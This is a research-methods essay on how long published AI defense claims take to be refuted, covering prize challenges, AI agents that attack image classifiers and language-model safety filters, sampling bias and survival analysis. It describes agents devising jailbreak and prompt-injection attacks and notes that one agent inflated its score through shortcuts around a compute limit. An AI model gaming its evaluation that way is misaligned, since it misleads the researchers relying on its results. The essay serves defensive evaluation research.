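The 2024 NeurIPS competition *Erasing the Invisible* asked teams to remove invisible watermarks from images without visibly damaging them. It attracted 298 teams and 2,722 submissions. On average, the five best teams in each of its two tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the images. The organizers ranked teams by their final results, so the competition was designed to find the strongest attack rather than the earliest. The attacks are evidence only against the watermarks and settings the organizers chose, so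 a coder has to match those watermarks and settings to each designer's claim.

Older contests had the same limitation. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, describes one in which attackers could see only a network's final decision. Croce and colleagues point out that contests with a fixed deadline record the best defenses only as of that deadline.

### Why a challenge measures something else

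The lag between two papers has three parts:

$$L = \text{wait for an attacker} + \text{time to find the attack} + \text{time to publish}$$

A challenge removes most of the wait for a refutation because attackers start testing the defense on the first day. It also shortens the time to publish, since participants only need to submit a result. Attackers in a challenge might have broken ME-Net in days instead of nine months, even though the defense would have been just as weak.

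A prize also changes how many people try, and the clock stops at the first success. Suppose that each attacker works independently, has the same chance of success every day and would need $m$ days on average. With $n$ attackers, the average time to the first success is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{first success}] = \frac{m}{n}$$

If one attacker would need 300 days on average, 100 attackers would need an average of three. Real attackers share ideas and differ in skill, so the reduction could be smaller or larger, but more attackers clearly shorten the time.

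Hours of work are therefore more informative than days. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's demonstration equal about two years of full-time work for one person, done in one week. Anthropic had earlier offered up to $15,000 to invited testers of a previous version, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. Counting days makes the later version look much weaker, even though the two results are compatible when measured in hours. However, the versions differed and both totals are estimates.

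Challenges that nobody wins also need careful interpretation. The empty first leaderboard in Madry's challenge could mean that many people tried and failed, or that hardly anyone tried. Coders should record each challenge separately from the main lag, along with the number of active participants, the hours they spent, the prize and what they were allowed to see. If a challenge produces public evidence that meets the definition of a refutation, the date of that evidence can end the claim's lag, but coders should flag the row so that analysts can exclude it.

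## Experiments with automated attackers

A prize challenge can have hundreds of people attacking one defense from the first day, but nobody can organize one for every paper. An AI agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results) could in principle test each claim as soon as it appears. Agents have already broken published defenses, and in 2026 they designed attacks that outperformed those of human researchers. But the defenses in these experiments were months or years old, so the results don't yet show that agents shorten the lag.

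### AutoAdvExBench

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break defenses for image classifiers. The agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that the defended network misclassifies. The researchers found the defenses by searching ten years of papers on the preprint server arXiv.

| Step | Papers left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
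| Download the papers | 612,495 | |
| A simple classifier picks out work on adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 | About 2% |
| GPT-4o picks out possible defenses | 1,652 | About 16% |
| The researchers keep varied defenses with public code | 211 | 13% |
| The researchers get the code to run | 46 | 22% |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses exist in more than one version. The researchers added 24 simplified defenses from a Google self-study course that Carlini had co-written, which presents published methods in a form that is easy to analyze.

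The last step removed 165 papers. The code for most of them still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software or came without instructions. A dataset of claims would have to list the claims in all 165 papers as unresolved. The researchers also kept only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, one of the rare methods that hold up. The share of these defenses that agents break is therefore not an estimate of the share of all published defenses that fail.

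An attack counts as a success if it cuts a network's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. The first two rows below come from the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added the other two in the version published at ICML that July.

| Attacker | Research defenses broken | Simplified defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
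| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

(The 13% is slightly uncertain. The March text counts 6 of 51, which is nearer 12%, and a caption counts 9.)

Results on the simplified defenses are a poor guide to results on research code. Opus 4 did only slightly better than 3.5 Sonnet on the simplified set but broke more than twice as many research defenses. Much of the difficulty with research code was ordinary engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 research defenses into a form it could attack, and no model in the March version broke any of the 16 that used an old version of TensorFlow. Without those 16, 3.7 Sonnet's score rises from 11 of 51 to 11 of 35, or 31%, which is probably a better estimate of its performance on new code.

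The agents cut the original Sabre's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% and one revision's from 87.9% to 18.6%. Another revision's accuracy stayed at 99.2%, although Carlini had already reported breaking every version.

The July scores appear to be the latest. As of March 2026, the site that hosts the agents' logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have improved since July, so current ones could probably score higher than 37%.

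A success on this benchmark isn't necessarily a refutation. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses. Their rule also ignores what the designers claimed. The adversarially trained network that Madry's group released gets 87.14% of unaltered images right, so an attack that left it with 43.5% would count as a success, even though it would remove only 5% of the 45.8% accuracy the group claimed under attack. Conversely, if a network gets 90% of unaltered images right and its designers claim 80% under attack, an attack that leaves 50% would remove 38% of the claimed accuracy. That is a partial refutation, but the benchmark would count it as a failure.

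### Claudini

In *Claudini* (March 2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents the broader task of inventing better algorithms for attacking language models. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published methods and their scores. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new method, wrote the code, ran it on a fixed computing budget and read the result. The researchers then tested the best methods on cases the agent had not seen. All of these attacks require access to the target model's weights.

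| | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | MetaSecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of defense | Filter that labels messages safe or unsafe | Model trained to resist prompt injection |
| Where the agent developed its attack | On the same model, with one harmful request | On three smaller, unrelated models |
| Arithmetic operations per attack in the final test | $3 \times 10^{17}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Test cases | 40 harmful requests | 50 documents with an injected instruction |
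| Best older method | 47.5% | 82% |
| Best agent-designed method | 80% | 100% |

On the filter, the results correspond to 19 and 32 of the 40 requests, and a separate search by the same kind of agent reached 75%. The 82% for MetaSecAlign already reflects tuning with a standard program, which the researchers ran for 100 trials on each of 25 older methods.

These figures changed a lot between versions. At first, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agent's method on the filter and at most 10% for older methods. On MetaSecAlign, they reported 100% for the agent's method and 56% for older methods, an advantage of 44 points that has since shrunk to 18. ICML's website lists *Claudini* twice, once with each set of figures. At least part of the change came from the test itself, because the same agent-designed method has a success rate of 40% in the appendix and 75% in the current results.

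### Can anyone automate an adaptive attack?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their study of thirteen defenses that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs careful tuning to its target. *AutoAdvExBench*, which Tramèr and Carlini co-wrote, contradicts the strict form of that claim, since its agents read unfamiliar research code and wrote attacks that worked on some of it. But the agents followed steps that people had designed from experience, and the researchers report that coding agents built for other benchmarks broke nothing.

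The 2025 results fit well with a weaker form of the position, that automation can't yet replace an expert. Tramèr's team broke all the defenses it tested, while the best ensemble of agents broke 37% of those on its list. Part of the gap exists because the agents' list included defenses that hold up.

*Claudini* is less relevant to this question than its scores suggest. Its attack on MetaSecAlign came from a search on unrelated models, so the agent had not adapted it to that defense. The attack on the filter is closer to an adaptive one. Panfilov and colleagues argue that such searches should be "the minimum bar for defense evaluation". This is reasonable, but passing that bar does not show that a defense would withstand an expert attacker.

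### Higher success rates and shorter lags

Better agents find attacks faster. In *Claudini*, a search by a GPT-5.5 agent took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. But when the lag is long, most of it is usually the time before anyone starts looking for an attack, and a better agent shortens that only if someone runs it sooner.

*Claudini* appeared 213 to 273 days after MetaSecAlign's designers made their claim, but Nasr and colleagues had already refuted that claim, so *Claudini*'s 100% success rate doesn't change the lag. The older methods reached 82% in the same test, which would also have refuted a claim of near-zero attack success under those conditions.

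The claims in *AutoAdvExBench* were even older. Its newest defense paper appeared in August 2024, at least 182 days before the first results, and its oldest, on defensive distillation, appeared in 2015.

Even if somebody ran an agent on every new paper, the typical lag might not change. Suppose that people working without agents would refute every flawed claim after 200 days, and that an agent finds 37% of the flaws within a week. The average lag becomes

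$$0.37 \times 7 + 0.63 \times 200 \approx 129 \text{ days}$$

but the median stays at 200. Once the agent finds more than half of the flaws, the median drops to a week or less.

### Testing every new paper

To find out whether agents shorten the lag, a team could run a fixed agent on every new defense paper in the week it appears and log both failures and successes. The team would need to set the rule for including papers in advance, so that nobody can pick weak-looking ones. Before the agent starts, an annotator would record each claim, its threat model and the figure it reports.

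The model, its instructions, its computing budget and the number of attempts have to stay the same. If the team upgraded the agent halfway through, later claims would seem to fail faster even if they were no weaker. The team could run newer agents alongside as a separate series. A model with downloadable weights is the safest choice for the fixed agent, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

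Each run would end in one of five ways:

| Outcome | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| The designers released no code | Untested, with another attempt if code appears |
| The code does not run | Untested |
| The agent can't produce a working attack | Open, with almost no evidence either way |
| The attack runs properly but the defense holds | Open, having survived an automated test |
| The claimed protection falls by at least 20% | Possible refutation, for a person to check |

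If a log grouped the middle three outcomes as "not broken", the agents' results would look like much stronger evidence for a defense than they are.

The 1,652 possible defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* average about three a week over ten years, which is a manageable number. Its agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so running the most expensive one on the whole list would have cost about $6,200. Paying people to get the code running and check each possible refutation would cost more. More of the code should run in the week of publication than years later, because the software it needs will still be current.

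The team also needs a comparison group, because its refutations could discourage others from testing the same claims. It could tell all designers about confirmed flaws immediately, publish a random half of the refutations at once, and hold back the other half for 90 days. The IEEE symposium's advice on deployed systems allows a delay of that length. The team could then measure how often outsiders independently find the flaws in the delayed half within 90 days. Coders should flag the rows for these claims, since the experiment lengthens their recorded lags.

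### Missed flaws and false refutations

An automated test would miss some very common flaws. When a defense gave misleading gradients, as defensive distillation did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes managed to run an attack but never found the right fix. Agents may also struggle with new types of defense. In *Claudini*, the agents mostly recombined and retuned existing methods. Opus 4.6 did much worse when it started with one method instead of 33, with a best training score of 2.12 instead of 0.12 (lower is better). If a defense is the first of its kind, there may be no collection of attacks to start from.

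Attacks on image classifiers are also unusually easy to score, because a program can count wrong labels. It takes more judgment to check whether an attacker has removed a watermark without spoiling the text, or whether a model still retains information that unlearning was meant to remove. An agent that relies on another model for that judgment can mistake a failed attack for a successful one, or the reverse.

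An agent can also produce false refutations, because it may improve its score without improving its attack. In one *Claudini* run with 189 variants, about half came from two shortcuts. One was to start from the results of earlier runs, which got around the computing limit. Panfilov and colleagues noticed and labeled these variants, but in a weekly test of new papers, someone would have to check for such shortcuts every time.

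The test conditions can also differ from those in the claim. Panfilov and colleagues ran their final tests of the two models in the table on copies with weights rounded to 4 bits, and rounding alone could weaken a defense. Their attacks also chose tokens directly. Some of those token sequences may change when converted to text and back, so an attacker who can only send text might not be able to use them. *AutoAdvExBench* limited how much each pixel could change for every defense, but the designers of defensive distillation had limited the number of pixels changed. A success against that defense would therefore be outside the scope of their claim.

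Even a low error rate matters. Suppose 60 of 100 new claims are flawed and the agent catches 22 of them, but also wrongly rejects 2 of the 40 sound ones. Then 2 of its 24 refutations, or one in 12, would be false.

Certified defenses, which have a proven minimum accuracy under attack, can help the team catch errors in the experiment. If the agent stays within the threat model and reports a lower accuracy on the same images, the test, the proof or the code must contain a mistake. The team should also include undefended networks, because an agent that can't break one of those isn't working properly.

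## Which claims get tested and which are left alone

Nearly all the refutations on record come from people who chose their own targets. They tend to start with famous papers with working code from leading conferences, and may never get to the rest. This attention bias distorts the data. Survivorship bias distorts it further if a coder starts from the refutations that people remember, because the coder will miss the claims that held and the claims that nobody tested.

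A list of remembered refutations can't show how often claims are refuted, because every claim on it was. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 study of automated attackers, Carlini and colleagues note that later work has shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective. Carlini worked on four of the five studies they cite. A list of these refutations leaves out adversarial training, which has withstood expert attacks since 2017, and most other defenses. The same study's search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defense, so thirty is roughly 2%. Some of those papers don't propose defenses, and other groups have published refutations too, but even if the true share were five times higher, the list would omit nine in ten papers.

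### Where attackers look first

Graph neural networks classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers, and an attacker can fool them by adding or removing links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses into categories and tested seven (14%). They usually chose the most cited defense in a category, and gave priority to defenses from well-known venues and those with public code. None of the seven was as robust as its designers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network.

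They chose all seven defenses before running any experiments and reported every result, so they could not have dropped the defenses that held. But this does not prevent attention bias. Of the 42 defenses they did not test, 29 were less prominent defenses in the categories they tested. The other 13 belonged to two categories they excluded. One of these includes adversarial training, so the exclusion may have removed some defenses that were likely to hold.

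For their 2020 batch, Tramèr and colleagues chose only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, taking acceptance as a sign that independent reviewers had found the defense interesting and sound. Carlini writes that many defenses posted as preprints have obvious flaws and never get accepted, but that reviewers also reject good papers that claim protection only against a limited attacker, because they expect a defense to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Requiring acceptance therefore excludes some of the worst claims and some of the most careful ones. We can't tell from this whether accepted defenses fail more or less often than the rest.

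Old software makes some claims hard to test, as it did with the 16 TensorFlow defenses that no agent broke in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*. People can work around this, but it takes time. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) converted one defense from TensorFlow to another library and rewrote a second because the MATLAB code they received was hard to use. Since code gets harder to run every year, a claim that nobody tests early becomes less likely to be tested at all, and it will then look as if it has held up for a long time.

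Attackers also choose which claim within a paper to test. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022), a paper on replication in economics and psychology, treats this as a separate step from choosing the paper. In one large psychology project, the replicators took the last experiment in each article, which has little to do with how strong the result was. In an economics project, they took the result that the original authors had emphasized most, so the findings apply only to emphasized results. Attackers of AI defenses follow no common rule. Bryniarski and colleagues tested each defense on the dataset where it did best, while the team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses skipped MNIST if a paper also covered a larger dataset.

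### The honeypot defense

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, proposed defending an image classifier by planting weaknesses in it, called trapdoors or honeypots. An attacker's program searching for a way to fool the network would drift towards these weaknesses, and the resulting image would set off a recognizable pattern inside the network. A detector could then reject the image. Carlini broke this defense in September 2020, in a recorded session of two and a half hours.

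The paper that proposed the honeypots defense reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced it to 0.02 without exceeding the limit on changes to the image. Guessing would give 0.5, so this is a full refutation.

The first version of the preprint dates from 18 April 2019, and Carlini posted his recording on 15 September 2020. If the April version already contained the claim, the lag is 516 days, about 5,000 times as long as the attack took. According to the designers, Carlini approached them and offered to test the defense after CCS, a leading security conference, had accepted the paper. The preprint had been public for more than a year by then.

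Carlini writes that it is not unusual to take two and a half hours from first looking at the code to the final break, and that the attacks in the 2020 batch took similarly long. At that rate, thirteen attacks would take about 33 hours, less than one person's working week. The team of four spent two months on the batch, presumably because they also had to read the papers, try ideas that failed, check the results and write them up. Two months is still much shorter than the age of some of those claims, at least one of which had stood for 416 days or more.

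The lag doesn't always show how difficult an attack was. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on one of the seven defenses they studied and three days for another. They published both results in the same paper, so both refutations have the same date.

The 516-day lag is better described as the wait for a skilled outsider to try breaking the defense than as the wait for anyone to try. Shan and colleagues had already tried an attack with the same mathematical form as Carlini's first attempt, and it had failed. Carlini writes that he can't explain why his succeeded. He had also been breaking defenses for years, so a newcomer would need longer than his two and a half hours.

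The next lag was shorter, at 246 to 275 days. Shan and colleagues changed the defense so that the detector checks a random selection of the network's internal signals. They reported that this lowered the success rate of one of Carlini's attacks on MNIST from nearly 90% to 40%, and called the result preliminary. Carlini did not test the new version. It became public on 28 September 2020. In June 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues, with Carlini as a co-author, reported a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 5%. The designers, who had reported 2%, confirmed that the altered images got past their detector. The attacks on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes of computing.

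In the same paper, Bryniarski and colleagues broke three other defenses from leading venues and described all four as "previously unbroken". That phrase can mean either that several experts had tried and failed to break a defense or that no one had tried, and the difference matters for a dataset.

### The supply of testers

Carlini estimated in 2020 that each conference received 50 to 100 defenses, which comes to 150 to 300 across what were then the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. His team tested 13 in two months, a pace of 78 a year. Testing every submission within a year would therefore have taken two to four such teams working full time, though some papers were probably submitted to more than one conference.

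Waseda University, which continues Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, including 226 in August. Most of these are probably not defenses. In the *AutoAdvExBench* search, about 16% of the papers on adversarial machine learning were possible defenses. At that rate, about 450 of the papers Waseda added would be possible defenses, enough to occupy six teams.

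In his 2024 post on the Sabre defense, Carlini estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of people could break such defenses, and finds it strange that dozens of them aren't racing to break each new paper. By then he had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to the next break. The offer covers only four leading security conferences, because there are too many machine learning conferences, so even this small incentive favors prominent papers.

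Some defenses go untested partly because researchers get little credit for testing just one. Carlini and colleagues write that academics don't usually regard breaking one defense as a research contribution, and that published attack papers tend to break many at once. Someone who has broken one defense therefore has a reason to wait until they have broken several more, which makes lags longer and gives many of them the same end date.

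Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers. Although there are more attack papers, the figures do not show how many of the 518 defenses anyone tested. Zhang counts a paper as an attack paper if it mainly demonstrates or studies a way to exploit a weakness, even if the system it attacks has no defense. The figures also cover subjects such as stealing models and working out whose data a model learned from.

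Zhang warns that the figures reflect what reviewers chose to cite rather than everything researchers published, and that recent papers are underrepresented. The figures also depend heavily on which reviews are included. Counting a paper once for each review that cites it gives 787 attacks and 563 defenses, a ratio of 1.4. Leaving out one review of attacks on image classifiers lowers the ratio to 1.1, and leaving out one on certified defenses instead raises it to 1.9.

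Zhang's breakdown by venue may be more useful for explaining lags. The papers from security conferences include 189 attacks and 90 defenses, but those from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR include slightly more defenses than attacks. Many defenses may therefore be presented to an audience less used to attacking them, but it is unknown whether researchers take longer to test them.

### Failed attacks and weak attacks

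A failed attack is evidence that a claim holds, but it rarely gets published. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, partly because reviewers reject them, they take time to write up and they attract few citations. If five people attack a defense and give up, the public record looks the same as if nobody had tried. Carlini points out that someone who has spent six months designing a defense has nothing to gain from breaking it, because they could not publish the result.

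Batch re-evaluations give some idea of how many failed attacks are missing from the published record. The four batches reported failures as well as successes, and still broke 42 of 44 defenses at least in part. If expert attacks on prominent defenses often failed, more of these defenses should have survived. So there are probably few missing failures for prominent image defenses. There is no similar check on obscure defenses.

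Weak attacks can also pass as refutations. Zhang argues that researchers judge attacks more leniently than defenses, because an attack needs to succeed only once, perhaps under favorable conditions, while a defense has to work everywhere. This matters more for language models than for image classifiers, because somebody has to decide whether a language model's answer is really harmful.

Researchers often use another model to grade whether a jailbreak succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated grading methods and found that their agreement with people varied substantially, even when all used the same underlying model. One of the strongest counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset and 3.9% on another.

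Such errors add up when an attacker gets many tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in $K$ failed attempts as

$$1 - (1 - f)^K$$

where $f$ is the grader's false positive rate and its errors are independent. With $f = 0.058$ and ten attempts for each harmful request, the result is 45%. A perfect defense would then appear to fail on 45% of requests. If its designers had claimed a success rate near zero and every attack worked on the unprotected model, a coder would record a partial refutation of a true claim. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the figure could be lower, but a coder should not accept such a refutation until a person has read a sample of the supposed successes.

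Unpublished failed attacks and falsely reported successes both make defenses look worse than they are. Attention bias can hide flaws, because a flawed claim that nobody tests still counts as unrefuted. The net effect depends on the denominator the analyst uses.

### An invented set of 100 claims

Suppose 100 claims become public on the same day and an analyst collects data on them three years later. Twenty of the claims are prominent, and 16 of these are flawed. The other 80 are obscure, and 40 of these are flawed. The true share of flawed claims is 56%. An expert could find any of the flaws in three days.

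In those three years, people test 15 of the prominent claims and eight of the obscure ones. They refute 12 prominent claims and four obscure ones, and fail to refute the other seven. They publish all 16 refutations but only two of the seven failed attempts. They refute the prominent claims after 60, 80, 100, 120, 150, 180, 220, 250, 300, 350, 400 and 500 days, and the obscure ones after 500, 650, 800 and 950 days.

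| What the analyst counts | Refuted | Apparent refutation rate | Median lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutations of prominent claims | 12 of 12 | 100% | 200 |
| All published refutations | 16 of 16 | 100% | 275 |
| All published tests | 16 of 18 | 89% | 275 |
| All tests, published or not | 16 of 23 | 70% | 275 |
| All claims | 16 of 100 | 16% | 275 |

Every row is an accurate count, but none of the rates is close to 56%. The two rates of 100% come from counting only refutations. The 70% is too high because people tested prominent claims more often, and those were more often flawed. The 89% has the same problem, and leaving out the five unpublished failures adds another 19 points. The 16% is too low because it treats 77 untested claims as if they had held up.

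An analyst working from a list of famous refutations would be even further off on the median lag, reporting 200 days. Only 16 of the 56 flawed claims were refuted within three years, so the median for all of them is more than 1,095 days. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since every flaw took three days of work to find.

### Sampling, logging and weighting

The most reliable remedy is to choose a cohort of claims by a fixed rule before anyone knows which were refuted. According to *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017), Camerer and colleagues did this in experimental economics by replicating all 18 laboratory experiments of a certain type that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014, which reduces the worry that they picked easy targets.

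For safety claims, a team could build a cohort from every defense accepted at one conference in one year and a random sample of preprints from the same months. Without the preprints, the result would apply only to that conference. The team would also need a rule for picking one claim from each paper, such as a random draw. Papers whose code doesn't run have to stay in the cohort as untested claims, because dropping them would reintroduce the bias towards usable code.

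In the invented example, a team that tested 20 of the 100 claims, chosen at random, would expect to find about 11 flawed. Its estimate would fall within 20 percentage points of the true 56% about 95% of the time. That is imprecise, but it takes fewer tests than the 23 that people ran, and it isn't biased towards famous papers.

A public log of test attempts would help capture unpublished failures. Testers would register an attempt before they start, then add the hours they spent and the outcome, even if they gave up. In the example, a complete log would reveal the five unpublished failures and lower the apparent refutation rate from 89% to 70%. It would also show when each attempt began, so an analyst could separate the time a claim waited for a tester from the time spent testing it. Getting people to use the log would be difficult. *Reproducibility* recommends more funding for workshops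 that reward negative results, and mentions one at NeurIPS that ran a debunking challenge. A log entry takes far less effort than a workshop paper but earns less credit.

If a team has to use the tests that already exist, it can give more weight to claims that were unlikely to be tested. Let $p_i$ be the chance that somebody tests claim $i$, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the test refutes it and 0 if it holds. The weighted refutation rate is

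$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i r_i / p_i}{\sum_i 1 / p_i}$$

where both sums run over the tested claims. In the example, the chance is 15/20 for a prominent claim and 8/80 for an obscure one, so each tested obscure claim stands for ten:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{12/0.75 + 4/0.1}{15/0.75 + 8/0.1} = \frac{16 + 40}{20 + 80} = 56\%$$

The estimate matches the true rate exactly, but only because the numbers are convenient. If one more of the eight obscure claims had turned out to be flawed, the estimate would have risen to 66%. The method also needs all the failed tests, so it works badly without a log of them.

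Analysts have to estimate each $p_i$ from observable features, such as the venue, the available code and the number of citations. They should count citations at a fixed early date, because a refutation can itself attract citations. Weighting also can't represent claims that had no chance of being tested, such as those whose code was never released and can't be rebuilt. And it assumes that testers choose at random among claims with similar observable features, but some don't. Carlini writes that when a paper shows signs of a badly flawed evaluation, the defense is usually easy to break. If testers pick obscure papers because they look weak, the weighted rate will be too high.

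The weights correct the refutation rate but not the lag. Applying them to the 16 lags in the example raises the median from 275 to 650 days, but the true median is more than 1,095 days. The weights use the lags of the tested obscure claims to represent 36 flawed claims that nobody tested. Those 36 have not been refuted yet, so their lags are censored.

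## Estimating the typical delay

An analyst who drops censored claims (those not yet refuted) underestimates the typical lag, since a claim that has already stood for two years must have a lag of more than two years. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, which in this case is a refutation.

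### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The survival function $S(t)$ is the share of claims that are still unrefuted $t$ months after they became public. The usual way to estimate it when some claims are censored is the Kaplan–Meier formula:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

The $t_i$ are the months in which at least one refutation appeared, and $d_i$ is the number of claims refuted in month $t_i$. The number of claims at risk, $n_i$, is the number that were unrefuted and still under observation just before $t_i$. A censored claim counts as at risk until its last check.

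In an invented example of ten claims, testers refute five of them 1, 3, 3, 8 and 14 months after publication. The other five are still unrefuted when a coder last checks them, at 6, 12, 24, 24 and 24 months.

| Month | Event | At risk | Factor | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One refutation | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | Two refutations | 9 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 6 | Last check of one claim | 7 | None | 70% |
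| 8 | One refutation | 6 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 12 | Last check of one claim | 5 | None | 58% |
| 14 | One refutation | 4 | 3/4 | 44% |
| 24 | Last check of three claims | 3 | None | 44% |

The median delay is 14 months, the first time at which $S(t)$ is 50% or lower. The estimate is too short if it uses only the five refuted claims (3 months) or treats each last check as a refutation (10 months).

Ten claims give a very rough estimate. The standard error of $S(t)$ is approximately

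$$S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{t_i \le t} \frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i - d_i)}}$$

which is about 17 percentage points at month 14. A simple 95% confidence interval for the share still unrefuted then runs from about 10% to 78%. Because the upper end stays above 50%, the data set no upper limit on the median.

The method assumes that claims that drop out would have been refuted at the same rate as those still at risk. This is reasonable if a claim drops out at 6 months only because it was published 6 months before the data were collected, but less so if newer claims are harder to refute than older ones or face more skilled attackers.

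Kaplan–Meier also does nothing about attention bias, because the claims at risk include those that nobody has tried to break.

### Truncation, sound claims, batches and abandoned methods

The Kaplan–Meier estimator requires data on unrefuted claims, and a dataset built from refutations has none. The missing claims include every flawed claim whose refutation hasn't appeared yet. Statisticians call this omission right truncation, and it makes recent claims look as if they are refuted quickly.

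*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) measured the time from publication to retraction for 2,047 articles in PubMed, an index of medical research. The average was 49.82 months for articles published by 2002 and 23.82 months for later ones. This difference may overstate how much faster journals became, because the researchers collected their list in May 2012 and so missed any later retractions. An article from January 2011 could be on the list only if its retraction took 16 months or less, while the longest delay on the list was 304 months.

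Grouping the same articles by year of retraction reverses the trend. The average delay is 29.60 months for retractions up to 2002 and 33.81 months for later ones. This comparison has a milder bias in the other direction. The oldest retracted article in PubMed dates from 1973, so the earliest retractions could not have had long delays.

Steen and colleagues warn that future retractions could raise the average delay for recent articles, and they tried to estimate how many were still to come. They assumed that journals retract every article that needs it within 200 months, and calculated that 68.41% of these retractions come within three years. Journals had retracted 151 articles from 2010, so the predicted total was $151/0.6841 \approx 221$. An analyst could do the same for safety claims, but the percentage comes from past retractions, so the prediction will be wrong if the pace changes.

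Sound claims cause a different problem, because they never fail. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that nobody will ever refute, and $S_f(t)$ is the survival function for the rest, then

$$S(t) = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,S_f(t)$$

The curve levels off at $\pi$, the share of claims that are sound, because those claims are never refuted. Suppose 60% of claims are sound, and half of the flawed ones are refuted within a year. After a year, 80% of all claims are still unrefuted. The median lag for flawed claims is 12 months, but there is no median for all claims because the curve never falls to 50%. The average lag for all claims would be infinite.

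A level stretch can also mean that testers have lost interest. In the invented example, the estimate stays at 44% from month 14 to month 24, and the three remaining claims could be sound or just untested. Adversarial training has gone unrefuted since 2017, but even that long record doesn't prove that it belongs in $\pi$. Analysts should therefore report the share of claims refuted by a fixed age as well as any median.

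When one re-evaluation tests several claims, their lags depend on one another. If the clock starts at submission, the curve for the nine defenses in the ICLR 2018 batch stays at 100% through day 96 and drops to 22% on day 97. The standard error formula treats the seven refutations as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

A common approximation gives the number of independent observations that $m$ related ones are worth:

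$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two lags in the batch. If it is 0.5, the lags for the 12 language model defenses that Nasr's team broke in 2025 give only about as much information as 1.8 independent lags.

Retractions have the same problem, since Joachim Boldt's and Naoki Mori's research groups accounted for 97 of the 374 retractions in 2011.

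One remedy comes from *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a study of security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. One flaw can affect several maintained versions and so appear in several rows. To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly draw flaws at random, keep each flaw's rows together, and recalculate the curve. An analyst of safety claims could draw whole batches in the same way. This works badly with only a handful of batches, so it also helps to recalculate the result with each batch left out in turn.

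When designers abandon a method, people stop testing claims about it, so those claims are neither confirmed nor refuted. Suppose this happened to the invented claims last checked at 6 and 12 months. The median delay would be 8 months if the designers had found flaws and somebody would have refuted both claims soon afterwards had testing continued, but 14 months if both claims were sound. An analyst can't tell from the data which median is right, and so should report both.

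Another option is to treat abandonment as a separate outcome. After 24 months, testers had refuted 50% of the ten claims, designers had abandoned 20%, and 30% were still open. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 56% is the share that testers would have refuted if designers had abandoned none.

### Comparing one year with another

To find out whether refutations are getting faster, an analyst has to follow each cohort of claims for the same length of time. Suppose the analyst collects data on two cohorts on 31 December 2025.

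| | Claims from 2021 | Claims from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 40 | 40 |
| Refuted within 12 months | 10 | 10 |
| Refuted later | 10 | 2 |
| Refuted so far | 50% | 30% |
| Refutations that took more than 12 months | 50% | 17% |
| Claims refuted within 12 months | 25% | 25% |

Both cohorts fared equally well in their first 12 months, the longest period for which every claim has been observed. An analyst who looked only at the refutations would wrongly conclude that they had become much faster, and one who looked at the share refuted so far might wrongly conclude that the newer claims were sturdier. The 12-month comparison requires ignoring refutations after 12 months, even though they are known. A longer window would capture slower refutations but would delay including the newest claims.

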